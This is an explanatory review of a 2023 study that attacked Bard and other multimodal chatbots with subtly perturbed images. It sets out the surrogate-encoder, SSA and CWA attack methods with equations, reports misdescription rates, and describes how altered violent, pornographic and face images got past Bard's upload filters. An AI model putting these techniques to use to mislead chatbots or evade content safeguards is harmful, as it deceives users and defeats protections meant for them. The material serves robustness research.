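# Dong et al. (2023), "How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?"

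## What did the paper test, and what was new about it?

In September 2023 nine researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and RealAI, a Chinese company that works on the security of AI systems, slightly altered 100 photographs and uploaded them to Google's chatbot Bard. Bard described 22 of them incorrectly. The researchers had worked out the changes entirely on openly available models, without access to Bard's internals.

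In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same images through three other commercial chatbots: GPT-4V (the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images), Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Like Bard, these are multimodal large language models (MLLMs), meaning language models that also take images as input. The team made further images to get past Bard's upload filters for faces and for violent or sexual content. Google has since renamed Bard to Gemini.

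### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is one that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while a person still sees the original content. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and says two groups independently found the first effective method for neural networks in 2013.

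"Slightly" needs a number. The usual one is the perturbation budget, written ε: the most that any colour value of any pixel may change. A digital photograph stores three such values per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. At ε = 16/255, the budget in the main Bard experiments, a value of 120 may move only between 104 and 136, which is about 6% of the full range in either direction. With $x$ for the original and $x^{adv}$ for the altered image, the condition is

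$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. Changes of this size can show up as faint grain on a smooth patch of sky, but people would still recognize what the photograph shows.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of similar size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, added random noise to 100 photographs, with a root-mean-square change of about 24 steps on the 0–255 scale (more than the Bard tests allowed). Five image classifiers still labelled over 66% of the noisy photographs correctly. When the team instead used one of the classifiers to compute adversarial changes of about that size, that classifier labelled none of the photographs correctly, and the other four labelled between 5% and 39% correctly.

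The difference lies in the direction of the change. A classifier's error on an image, its loss $J$, depends on every colour value, and anyone who holds the model's parameters can calculate the gradient: for each value, whether nudging it up or down makes the error grow. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

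$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Later methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

### Attacking a model from outside

Such a calculation requires white-box access (access to the model's internal parameters). Bard's users had only black-box access, meaning they could upload a picture and read the reply. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) distinguish black-box attackers who may query the target while they build their images from those who may not. The 22% comes from the more restricted setting, where attackers may not query the target. The researchers used a transfer attack, in which they computed the alterations on surrogate models (open models that stand in for the closed target) and then gave the images to Bard unchanged.

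An attack computed on one model can work on another partly because models trained for similar tasks have similar boundaries between one answer and another. Liu and colleagues plotted these boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish and found that those of five classifiers nearly coincided, even though the models' gradients pointed in unrelated directions. The direction that most quickly produces an error therefore differs between classifiers, but a large enough step out of one model's correct region often leaves the others' as well. An attacker can improve the odds by computing one alteration against several surrogates, since an alteration that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead a model the attacker has never seen.

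According to Kurakin and colleagues, the share of adversarial images that transfer from the surrogate to the target ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. It also depends on what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The headline figure for Bard counts any wrong description as a success.

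### How a chatbot reads an image

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are mostly pieces of words, and handles each token as a list of numbers. To add a picture to the sequence, an MLLM first uses a vision encoder to convert it into a list of numbers called an embedding.

Bard's design was never public, but open models show the usual arrangement. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL the vision encoder processes the image, a small network called a merger adapts the result, and the resulting vectors go into the language model's context like those of any other token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in the successor model, where the merger compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. Qwen3-VL's default encoder has about 400 million parameters, compared with 235 billion in its largest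 language model.

In a design like this the language model never receives the pixels. It gets the encoder's numbers and the user's question. If a perturbation pushes the embedding of a photograph towards that of some other object, the language model can write a perfectly fluent description of the wrong thing, and its size is not much help. (It might notice that a scene makes no sense, but a wrong object in a plausible scene gives it little to notice.)

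Two sets of experiments on LLaVA, an open MLLM, support this account. LLaVA and another open model, OpenFlamingo, both take their vision encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Robust CLIP* (2024) replaced LLaVA's encoder with a hardened version. LLaVA then resisted the attack while still giving good answers, which located the weakness, and a remedy, in the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether adversarial images made for one version of LLaVA also worked on versions with different encoders. The images transferred well within a family of encoders and poorly between families, even though every version used the same language model.

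A weakness common to many encoders can affect every chatbot built on them, but an attacker whose surrogates have little in common with the target's encoder should expect modest results. The researchers could not know which case applied to Bard. When Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) announced image input in *Bard's latest update*, they described it as bringing the capabilities of Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, into Bard, and gave no technical details. The 22% success rate therefore reflects both how fragile Bard was and how closely the surrogates happened to resemble its encoder, and nobody outside Google could separate the two.

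Images are also easier to attack than text. NIST points out that colour values vary almost continuously, so gradient methods apply to them directly, whereas an attacker who alters a sentence has to swap whole words or characters and keep the meaning intact. Dong and colleagues expected image perturbations to be harder to defend against for the same reason. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most attack research on MLLMs covers models that combine images and text, with far less on audio and video.

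### The researchers, and which Bard they tested

The group had specialised in transfer attacks for years. Three of the nine authors, Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, had also worked on *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which tackled an annoying trade-off. Attacks that take many steps almost always beat the surrogate, but they tend to exploit its quirks and then fail elsewhere. The remedy was to let each step follow an accumulated direction $g$ in place of the latest gradient alone:

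$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the gradients from earlier steps to keep. Images computed this way on one classifier, Inception v3, misled its successor, Inception v4, in 48.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the ordinary many-step attack and 28.2% for the single-step attack.

With this method, a Tsinghua team that included Dong and Zhu won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The team also won the defence track, with a different method. Kurakin and colleagues report that the winning untargeted attack misled the competing defences 78% of the time on average, but the most resistant defence only 14% of the time. The winning targeted attack reached 40%. The team had seen no transfer for its targeted images, so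 it aimed them at several well-known models in the hope that the defences were built on those. These results suggest that the 22% success rate against Bard is little guide to the rate against another target, and that an attacker who can spoil a description that often cannot necessarily choose what the chatbot will say instead.

The Bard experiments took their photographs from that competition's image set and used the largest of its four budgets (4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255). Their optimisation method, SSA-CWA, was newer. Four of the authors had published one half of it in March 2023.

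Google opened Bard to images on 13 July 2023, at first only in English. Dong and colleagues tested it on 10–15 September and posted the first version of the paper on 21 September. On 19 September, Google (2023) began to roll out what it called "Bard's most capable model yet". The 22% success rate was therefore measured on a version that Google was already replacing when the paper came out, though it is unclear whether the update changed how Bard processed images.

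Dong and colleagues released a second version on 14 October, adding results from a test of GPT-4V the day before. They then presented the work at R0-FoMo, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the robustness of large models. Both versions of the abstract still circulate, and the September one does not mention GPT-4V.

### What earlier work had left open

By then several groups had already used adversarial images against MLLMs, but the models were open ones such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. In *Image Hijacks*, first posted in the same month as the Bard paper, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) built images that made LLaVA output a chosen sentence, leak the contents of its conversation, ignore its safety training or treat a false statement as true. Every type of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. These attacks had far more ambitious goals than causing a wrong description and succeeded far more often,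 but the problem was different because the attackers had white-box access, meaning they could compute gradients through the model they were attacking. Dong and colleagues note that two earlier papers on breaking the safety training of MLLMs with images also assumed white-box access.

Closed commercial systems had also been targets since at least 2016. Liu and colleagues mention attacks from that year on machine learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but those attackers had supplied the training data themselves, and the images were small and simple. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, without knowing its model or training data. They computed targeted images on an ensemble of open classifiers and then tested them on Clarifai, the same basic method as the Bard experiment seven years later, but without a language model. Clarifai gave 76% of these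 images labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% labels close to the intended wrong one. The team judged this by eye because Clarifai used its own vocabulary of labels.

Google's own image service had already failed a cruder test. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, without using a surrogate or gradients. They added more of this noise until the service returned only irrelevant labels, which took 14.25% of the values on average. A single value could change by most of the scale, far more than a budget of 16/255 allows. A standard noise filter undid most of the damage. The result shows that the service coped badly with poor image quality, but it is only weak evidence about small, calculated changes.

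Within weeks of Bard's July update, Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already tested it on four images they called "adversarial samples" in *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?*, and it got all four wrong. The images came from Tiny-ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and were not computed to mislead a model. It is also unclear whether the corruption caused the errors, since Bard failed on clean photographs in the same study. It overlooked a door in one case and denied that a dog was near a television in another. The study reports no success rates. Researchers could not yet query Bard through a programming interface, which may also be why the September test stopped at 100 images.

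Dong and colleagues' new contribution was a systematic measurement of transfer attacks on commercial chatbots. They added calculated perturbations, within a stated size limit, to a common set of photographs and reported a success rate for each system. They also tried separately to get past Bard's filters. Transfer attacks were already known and had been used on a closed commercial product, Clarifai, but it was uncertain whether they would work on Bard. Clarifai returned a handful of labels for each picture, while Bard wrote whole descriptions with a large language model behind an image component of unknown design. Until September 2023, nobody had published a count of how often transfer attacks succeeded against such a system.

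## How were the misleading images made?

Dong and colleagues computed their alterations in two ways. The image embedding attack uses only vision encoders and pushes the embedding of a photograph away from its original value. The text description attack uses complete open MLLMs and alters the photograph so that they are likely to write a particular wrong sentence. Both stayed within the limit of 16/255. The embedding attack worked better on Bard and produced the 22% success rate.

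### The image embedding attack

With $x$ now standing for the altered image, $x_{nat}$ for the original and $f_1, \dots, f_N$ for the surrogate encoders, the attack solves

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_i(x) - f_i(x_{nat})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

For each encoder, the formula subtracts one embedding from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. If an embedding changed from (1, 0, 2) to (3, 0, 1), the squared distance would be 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more. The formula then adds the squared distances from several encoders, which favours alterations that disturb more than one of them. The published formula has no weights, so an encoder with larger numbers in its embeddings contributes more to the total.

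The attacker only has to make the altered image's embedding very different from the original's, which requires no label, caption or chosen wrong answer. A large enough change in the embedding should also change the description, but the new description may still be correct. The distance between the embeddings counts every change in their numbers equally, and some of those changes may reflect lighting or style rather than the main object.

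The surrogates were the vision encoders of three open models: CLIP, BLIP-2 (an MLLM), and ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network that cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Dong and colleagues chose three to balance success rate against computing time.

### The text description attack

An MLLM writes one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the user's prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence: three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 make a sentence with probability 0.09. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to optimise. For surrogate MLLMs $g_1, \dots, g_N$, a prompt $q$ and a chosen wrong sentence with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the attack solves

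$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P_{g_i}(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

under the same budget. The surrogates were BLIP-2, InstructBLIP (a relative of BLIP-2 with extra training in following instructions) and MiniGPT-4.

This attack has to aim for one specific wrong description, even though any wrong description would do. An attack on a classifier can simply make the one correct label unlikely, but a photograph has many correct descriptions. If the attacker makes "a panda eating bamboo" unlikely, the model can still write "a black-and-white bear chewing on a stalk". The attacker therefore raises the probability of one wrong description. Since probabilities sum to one, raising it to 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all the correct descriptions together. The embedding attack doesn't have this problem, because every correct description depends on the same embedding.

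The team used the target sentence only to compute the images. On Bard, they counted an attack as successful whenever the chatbot got the main object wrong, even if its answer was nothing like the target. They suggest that the text attack did worse because vision encoders resemble one another, while Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones and quite different from them. This is plausible, but the two attacks also used different sets of surrogate models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the objective.

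### Why an alteration can fail on a new model

Either objective is easy to satisfy on the surrogates, but making the result carry over to Bard is hard. Researchers usually explain this difficulty by analogy with overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. In a transfer attack, the attacker changes the image's colour values while the models stay fixed, so the surrogates correspond to the training examples and the target model to a new example.

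The trade-off in the 2017 momentum experiments is consistent with this. All of the many-step images misled the surrogate, but only 72.3% of the single-step images did. Dong and colleagues described the many-step images as overfitting the surrogate and the single-step images as underfitting it.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, made the analogy exact. They compare two averages for an altered image: its loss $L_E$ on the surrogates at hand, which the attacker can calculate, and its expected loss $L_P$ over all models of the kind, which the attacker cannot. (Here a high loss means a successful attack.) They then define the transferability error as the amount by which an image's $L_P$ falls short of the best achievable within the budget, and prove that

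$$\text{transferability error} \le 2 \sup |L_P - L_E|$$

where the supremum is the largest gap between the two averages on any input. If the surrogates represent the wider population well, an image that does well on them is close to the best possible. Their analysis favours surrogates that are numerous and varied. With only three surrogates, such a guarantee is weak, so the choice of optimisation method matters a good deal. Dong and colleagues combined two methods, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) and the common weakness attack (CWA).

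### SSA: varying the frequencies

An attacker with few surrogate models can simulate more of them. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* by altering the image's frequency content while computing gradients.

An image is equivalent to a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes across the picture and carry its broad contours, while high frequencies carry fine detail. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) gives the strength of each pattern, and its inverse (IDCT) recovers the image exactly. Long and colleagues calculated how strongly each frequency affected the loss of several classifiers and found marked differences between them. Different classifiers tend to look at the same part of a photograph, because the object is in one place, but they rely on different frequencies there. Changing the frequencies at random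 can therefore make one surrogate respond somewhat as another model would. The transformation is

$$T(x) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x + \xi) \odot M\big)$$

where $\xi$ is random noise, $M$ holds one random factor per frequency and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the published experiments the factors lay between 0.5 and 1.5, and each step averaged the gradients from 20 randomly transformed versions. These versions serve only to calculate the gradient. The finished image contains the resulting perturbation, which still has to respect the budget.

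For images computed on Inception v3, the momentum method alone misled Inception v4 in 50.6% of cases. Adding the spectrum changes raised this to 88.2%. Long and colleagues also ran the method without the DCT, applying the random factors directly to the colour values. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version's success rate was 15 percentage points higher on average across six classifiers. This is good evidence that the gain comes partly from changing the frequencies and not from randomness alone. However, all the targets were image classifiers. The transformed images also still pass through the same network, and the inventors of CWA point out that variants of a single model are usually less effective surrogates than separate models.

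### CWA: flat regions and nearby optima

CWA concerns what kind of solution the attacker should look for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, start from the average loss over all the models an attacker might face, with the sign chosen so that a low loss means a fooled model. For each model $f_i$, let $p_i$ be the optimum closest to $x$, meaning the nearby image at which that model's loss is locally lowest. Let $H_i$ be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around $p_i$. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

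$$L(f_i(x), y) \approx L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i (x - p_i)$$

The expansion has no first-order term because the slope at an optimum is zero. It is accurate only when $x$ is fairly close to $p_i$.

The first term on the right is the loss of each model at its own optimum. Chen and colleagues set it aside, citing proofs that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. (Those proofs concern the search for a network's weights, whereas this search is over images, so applying them here is a further assumption.) That leaves the second term, for which they derive an upper bound:

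$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - p_i)^\top H_i (x - p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

The norm $\|H_i\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$, summarizes the curvature in one number. An attacker can lower the bound by finding a region where the loss surfaces are flat, or one where the models' optima are close to $x$ and therefore to one another. Chen and colleagues call a point with both properties a "common weakness".

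For example, suppose an image has a single colour value $x$, and each of two surrogates has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(x-p)^2$, with curvature $h$ and optimum $p$. The altered image is at $x = 2$, midway between the two optima.

| Curvature $h$ | Optima of the two surrogates | Loss of each surrogate at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.005 |

Reducing the curvature to a quarter reduces the loss to a quarter. Bringing the optima ten times closer reduces the loss a hundredfold, because it depends on the square of the distance. Lower curvature also helps with a model the attacker has never seen. If that model's optimum is at 4, its loss at $x = 2$ is 8 with curvature 4, but only 2 with curvature 1. The attacker cannot change the models, but a real image has hundreds of thousands of colour values and the loss surfaces have many valleys, so the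 attacker can move $x$ towards a place where the surfaces are flatter and the optima are closer.

The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models, and it can fail when they are correlated. For example, if one model has curvature 4 and an optimum at distance 2, and another has curvature 1 and an optimum at distance 1, the average of curvature times squared distance is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. The product of the separate averages is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the supposed upper bound is lower than the quantity it should limit. Chen and colleagues argue intuitively that the two should be independent because curvature describes the shape of a loss surface and distance describes its position. The theorem also has a small error. It assumes zero covariance between curvature and distance, but the last step of the proof needs zero covariance between curvature and squared distance.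 Full independence would cover both. The bound is best read as a reason to try CWA, and the case for the method has to come mainly from experiments.

### Searching for a common weakness

Minimising the curvature directly would require third derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues instead adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique for training networks. Each round moves the image a short way in the direction that weakens the attack, then calculates the improving step from there. In the example with optima at 1 and 3, moving from 2 to 2.5 raises the average loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 4, but only by 0.125 when it is 1. Because the loss rises more where the curvature is high, the image tends to end up in a flatter region after many rounds.

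Closeness is harder to optimise because the attacker does not know where the optima are. A second theorem replaces the distances with something the attacker can calculate, the gradients $g_i$ of the $n$ surrogates:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x - p_i\|_2^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} g_i \cdot g_j$$

Here $M$ depends on the curvature, and the proof assumes that $x$ is optimal for the surrogates as a group, so their gradients cancel out. Under that assumption, the optima are closer together when the gradients conflict less. For example, if two surrogates have curvature 1 and optima at 1 and 3, their gradients at $x = 2$ are 1 and −1, and the product is −1. If the optima are at 1.9 and 2.1, the gradients are 0.1 and −0.1, and the product is −0.01.

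The actual algorithm maximises the cosine similarity of the gradients, which compares only their directions, because gradient sizes vary too much between models. It takes a small step for each surrogate in turn and measures each gradient at the point where the previous step ended. Chen and colleagues show by another Taylor expansion that the combined movement both lowers the loss and tends to align the gradients. But the theorem covers the dot product, not the cosine, and the difference can matter: in the one-dimensional example the cosine is −1 whether the optima are near or far. (One dimension allows only two directions, so the example is an extreme case.)

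CWA combines the two procedures by making the deliberately bad move first and then going through the surrogates one by one. SSA-CWA also uses SSA's random frequency changes when it computes gradients. In Chen and colleagues' classifier experiments, this combination needed 21 times as many model evaluations as the momentum method. For the Bard images, Dong and colleagues ran 500 rounds instead of Chen and colleagues' 10 but kept the other settings the same.

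### Does the method do what the theory predicts?

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss around their images and found that the surfaces were flatter and the models' optima closer together than with the momentum method alone. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models also rose, but only from 0.024 to 0.032, where 1 would mean identical directions. The gradients were still almost unrelated, so their alignment alone is unlikely to explain the large gains in success rate.

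Those gains depended on the surrogates. With six varied surrogates, including one transformer (the same type of network as ViT-B/16), adding the alignment procedure to the momentum method raised the success rate against ViT-B/16 by about 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues explain that plain averaging lets the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target. When they repeated the experiment with four ResNets, which are not transformers, SSA alone misled ViT-B/16 with 81.4% of the images, compared with 71.7% for SSA-CWA. SSA alone also did better against two other transformers, although SSA-CWA still did better against most of the non-transformer targets. The weaknesses that the four ResNets share may be specific to ResNets, in which case targeting them more precisely is a subtler form of overfitting.

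Later theory points the same way. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which proposed another attack that seeks flat regions, found that flatness helped in experiments but offered no theoretical explanation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supplied a bound in which flatness is one term among several. Leaving out some smaller terms, it reads

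$$\text{loss on targets} \le \text{loss on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \tfrac{1}{c_1} D(P_T \,\|\, P_S)$$

where a low loss again means a fooled model, $c_1$ is a constant and $D$ measures how differently the target models $P_T$ and the surrogate models $P_S$ respond to adversarial images. The overfitting analogy leaves out this last term, because it treats surrogates and targets as draws from the same population. Zheng and colleagues' own example of a mismatch is a ResNet surrogate with a transformer target, the combination on which CWA had lost ground.

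An attacker can reduce the first two terms by computation, but can only guess at $D$ when the target is closed. Dong and colleagues made such a guess about Bard when they chose their three encoders. The guess was good enough for CWA to help. In an earlier trial on Bard with the same encoders, Chen and colleagues found that adding CWA to SSA raised the share of misdescribed photographs by eight percentage points.

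## How often did the images fool the chatbots and pass Bard's filters?

Dong and colleagues took 100 photographs from the 2017 competition's set of 1,000, altered them within the budget of 16/255 and asked Bard to describe them. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, so an invented background detail or a wrong colour did not count. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* gives two examples of successful attacks, in which Bard mistook a giant panda's face for a woman and Bing Chat mistook a bald eagle for a cat and a dog.

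| Chatbot | Images | Main object wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Unaltered | 0% | 0–4% |
| Bard | Text description attack | 10% | 6–17% |
| Bard | Image embedding attack | 22% | 15–31% |
| Bing Chat | Image embedding attack | 26% | 18–35% |
| GPT-4V | Image embedding attack | 45% | 36–55% |
| ERNIE Bot | Image embedding attack | 86% | 78–91% |

The intervals are not from the paper. They follow from Wilson's formula for a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ trials,

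$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ and $n = 100$. They give the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. They allow only for the luck of which photographs ended up in the sample, and not for a chatbot answering the same question differently on another day, or for borderline judgements about what the main object is.

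### What the Bard figures support

The alterations clearly caused most of the errors, since Bard got the main object right in every unaltered photograph it described. Bard did fail on unaltered photographs in the July study by Qin and colleagues, but errors as minor as the overlooked door would probably not have counted in the September test.

It is less certain that the errors came from the calculated direction of the changes rather than from a grainier picture. Random noise of the same size would have been the natural control. The text attack can partly stand in for it, because its images were subject to the same limit and misled Bard less than half as often. If the two sets of images were about equally degraded, loss of quality alone explains at most about 10 of the 22 errors. The gap between the two attacks is fairly solid, because chance would produce one this large only about 2% of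 the time if they were equally effective.

Bard declined to describe 5% of the embedding images, 1% of the text-attack images and 1% of the unaltered photographs. A difference of four images is too small to show that the alterations triggered refusals.

The wording of the request should matter little for the embedding attack, because the attack doesn't use a prompt. Dong and colleagues checked this by also trying other prompts.

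The choice of photographs limits the result more. The competition set consists of images compatible with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled by object, so most have an obvious main subject, such as a panda or an eagle. The 22% applies to pictures of that kind. The rate is hard to predict for a scanned letter or a crowded street, where it isn't clear what would count as getting the main object wrong.

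### Was Bard the most robust of the four?

Dong and colleagues ranked Bard as the most robust chatbot and ERNIE Bot as the least. Their results support placing ERNIE Bot last and Bard ahead of GPT-4V, but Bard's lead over Bing Chat may be due to chance. If Bard and Bing Chat had the same underlying error rate, a gap of at least four images would turn up about half the time. The team would have needed roughly 1,800 images per chatbot to detect a true difference between 22% and 26% in four tests out of five.

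The comparison also depends on how refusals are counted. Bing Chat rejected 30% of the altered images, so it misdescribed 26 of the 70 it answered, or 37%. Bard misdescribed 22 of the 95 it answered, or 23%. Bard looks better on this measure, but the difference is still of borderline statistical significance, and the measure assumes that the images Bing Chat refused were no easier or harder than the rest. Someone who needs a correct description would count refusals as failures too, which gives 27% for Bard and 56% for Bing Chat. The original rates of 22% and 26% are more relevant if the only concern is confident wrong answers.

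The Decoder, a technology news site, supposed that Bing Chat used GPT-4V to read images. The images fooled Bing Chat in 37% of the cases it answered and GPT-4V in 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same vision model may therefore have been behind both products, with a stricter refusal policy at Microsoft. If so, Bing Chat's lower rate across all images would reflect more refusals rather than better image recognition.

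The same article says GPT-4V did worse than Bard because it tended to give at least a vague description instead of blocking the request. That can explain only a small part of the gap. Bard rejected five of the altered images, and even if it had described all five incorrectly, its error rate would have risen to 27%, still well below GPT-4V's 45%.

These rates, including Bard's 22%, are also imperfect measures of robustness because they depend partly on how closely each chatbot's encoder resembles the three surrogates. ERNIE Bot's 86% could mean that its vision component was unusually fragile, or that it closely resembled one of the surrogates. ERNIE Bot may also have been worse than Bard at describing unaltered photographs, so Bard's clean-image baseline can't be assumed to apply to it. Different surrogates might have produced a different ranking of the chatbots. Each rate is best read as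 the minimum share of photographs that could be altered, within this perturbation budget, to make the chatbot fail.

### Twenty photographs and three encoders

Before settling on three encoders, Dong and colleagues tried using fewer on Bard. One encoder alone had a success rate of 5%, and the other two each had 0%. Pairs reached 10–15%, and all three together reached 20%.

These percentages are imprecise because the trial used only 20 photographs, so each one accounts for five percentage points. Attacks built with a single encoder misled Bard on one, zero and zero photographs, depending on the encoder. Attacks built with two encoders misled it on two or three, and the attack built with all three misled it on four, one more than the best pair. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 42% for four out of 20 and 0% to 16% for zero out of 20, so the two overlap.

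Still, several encoders probably worked better than one here. The rate rose at each stage, every pair did better than every single encoder, and both the earlier classifier experiments and the theory of transfer predict such a rise. The trial gives almost no information about how much a third encoder added, or whether a fourth would have helped.

### The companion paper's lower figure

The same research group reported another set of Bard results, which look rather different. Chen and colleagues included them in the version of their CWA paper that appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where they describe the Bard paper as follow-up work. They also used 100 photographs from the competition set, the same three encoders and the same objective. But they sorted Bard's failures into three kinds:

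| Kind of failure | SSA at 16/255 | SSA-CWA at 16/255 | SSA at 32/255 | SSA-CWA at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescription | 4% (implied) | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| "Blindness" | 16% | 27% | 36% | 38% |
| Refusal | 2% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

The 4% follows from their statement that adding CWA raised misdescription by eight points.

At 16/255, SSA-CWA produced 12% misdescriptions in one paper and 22% in the other. The most obvious difference in method is that the first used 10 rounds of search and the second used 500. The extra rounds do not allow a larger change, because at the published step size a colour value can move by 3.2 steps on the 0–255 scale per round and so reaches the limit of 16 after five rounds in one direction. The other 495 rounds can only improve how the changes are arranged within that limit. This could well help, but nobody seems to have tested it on Bard by comparing 10-round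 and 500-round versions of the same images. Chen and colleagues did vary the number of rounds against 31 image classifiers, and CWA did better than the competing methods at every setting. That supports CWA as a method, but it does not show how much 500 rounds gain over 10 against a chatbot.

The scoring could explain part of the gap too. Chen and colleagues give an example of "blindness" but never define it. Since they list it separately from misdescription and refusal, it presumably covers replies in which Bard answered but failed to recognize what was in the picture. Dong and colleagues had no such category. If they counted some of these replies as errors about the main object, that alone would raise their rate. Their 22% falls between Chen and colleagues' rate for misdescriptions alone and the 39% that results from adding all the blindness cases.

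Two more things could explain the gap, so the evidence does not show that the extra rounds caused it. Google was updating Bard during these months, and the two tests may have used different versions. Chance alone would also produce a gap as wide as 12 against 22 about 6% of the time.

In Chen and colleagues' table, doubling the perturbation budget to 32/255 raised SSA-CWA's misdescription rate from 12% to 28%. The table gives only weak evidence that CWA itself helps against Bard. The improvement from 20% to 28% at the larger budget could easily be due to chance, and the one from an implied 4% to 12% at the smaller budget is borderline. Both results favor CWA, but the classifier experiments are much stronger evidence for it. Chen and colleagues also remark that SSA-CWA had a "substantially higher rejection rate", but this is based on four refusals against two at one budget and four against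 one at the other.

If the three categories do not overlap, 43% of the replies at 16/255 were seriously flawed after only 10 rounds. Dong and colleagues' strict criterion may therefore understate how often the images degraded Bard's answers, whichever misdescription rate is correct.

### Bard's filters for faces and toxic images

To protect privacy, Bard refused images that contained faces. It also refused violent, bloody or pornographic images. Dong and colleagues tested separately whether altered images could pass each filter.

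The team tested the face filter on photographs from two research collections, FFHQ (high-quality portraits) and Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW (mostly news photographs of public figures). At 16/255, the budget of the main experiments, 4% of the FFHQ images and 8% of the LFW images passed. At 32/255, the rates were 7% and 38%. To test the other filter, the team collected 100 violent, bloody or pornographic images by hand, and 36% of them passed at 16/255 (95% interval about 27–46%).

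Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial images can "easily" evade Bard's defences. That is fair for the toxicity filter, which let through more than a third of the altered images, but much less so for the face filter. At the main budget, the face filter stopped at least 92% of the altered images from each collection. The 38% figure came from only one collection, at double the budget.

The paper gives a baseline with unaltered images for the description test but not for the filter tests, and a filter on a consumer product certainly misses some images. If Bard's toxicity filter already let through 10 of the 100 unaltered images, the alterations would account for at most 26 of the 36 percentage points. For faces at 16/255, an ordinary miss rate of a few percent could explain the whole result. One example in the July study by Qin and colleagues is labeled "Image Removed", so Bard was already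 filtering uploads by then, but the study has too few examples to estimate a miss rate.

Comparing the two budgets provides a partial control for LFW. If the photographs were comparable, the same share would have passed without alteration at both budgets, so the rise from 8% to 38% must come from the stronger alterations. The rise for FFHQ, from 4% to 7%, is too small to mean much.

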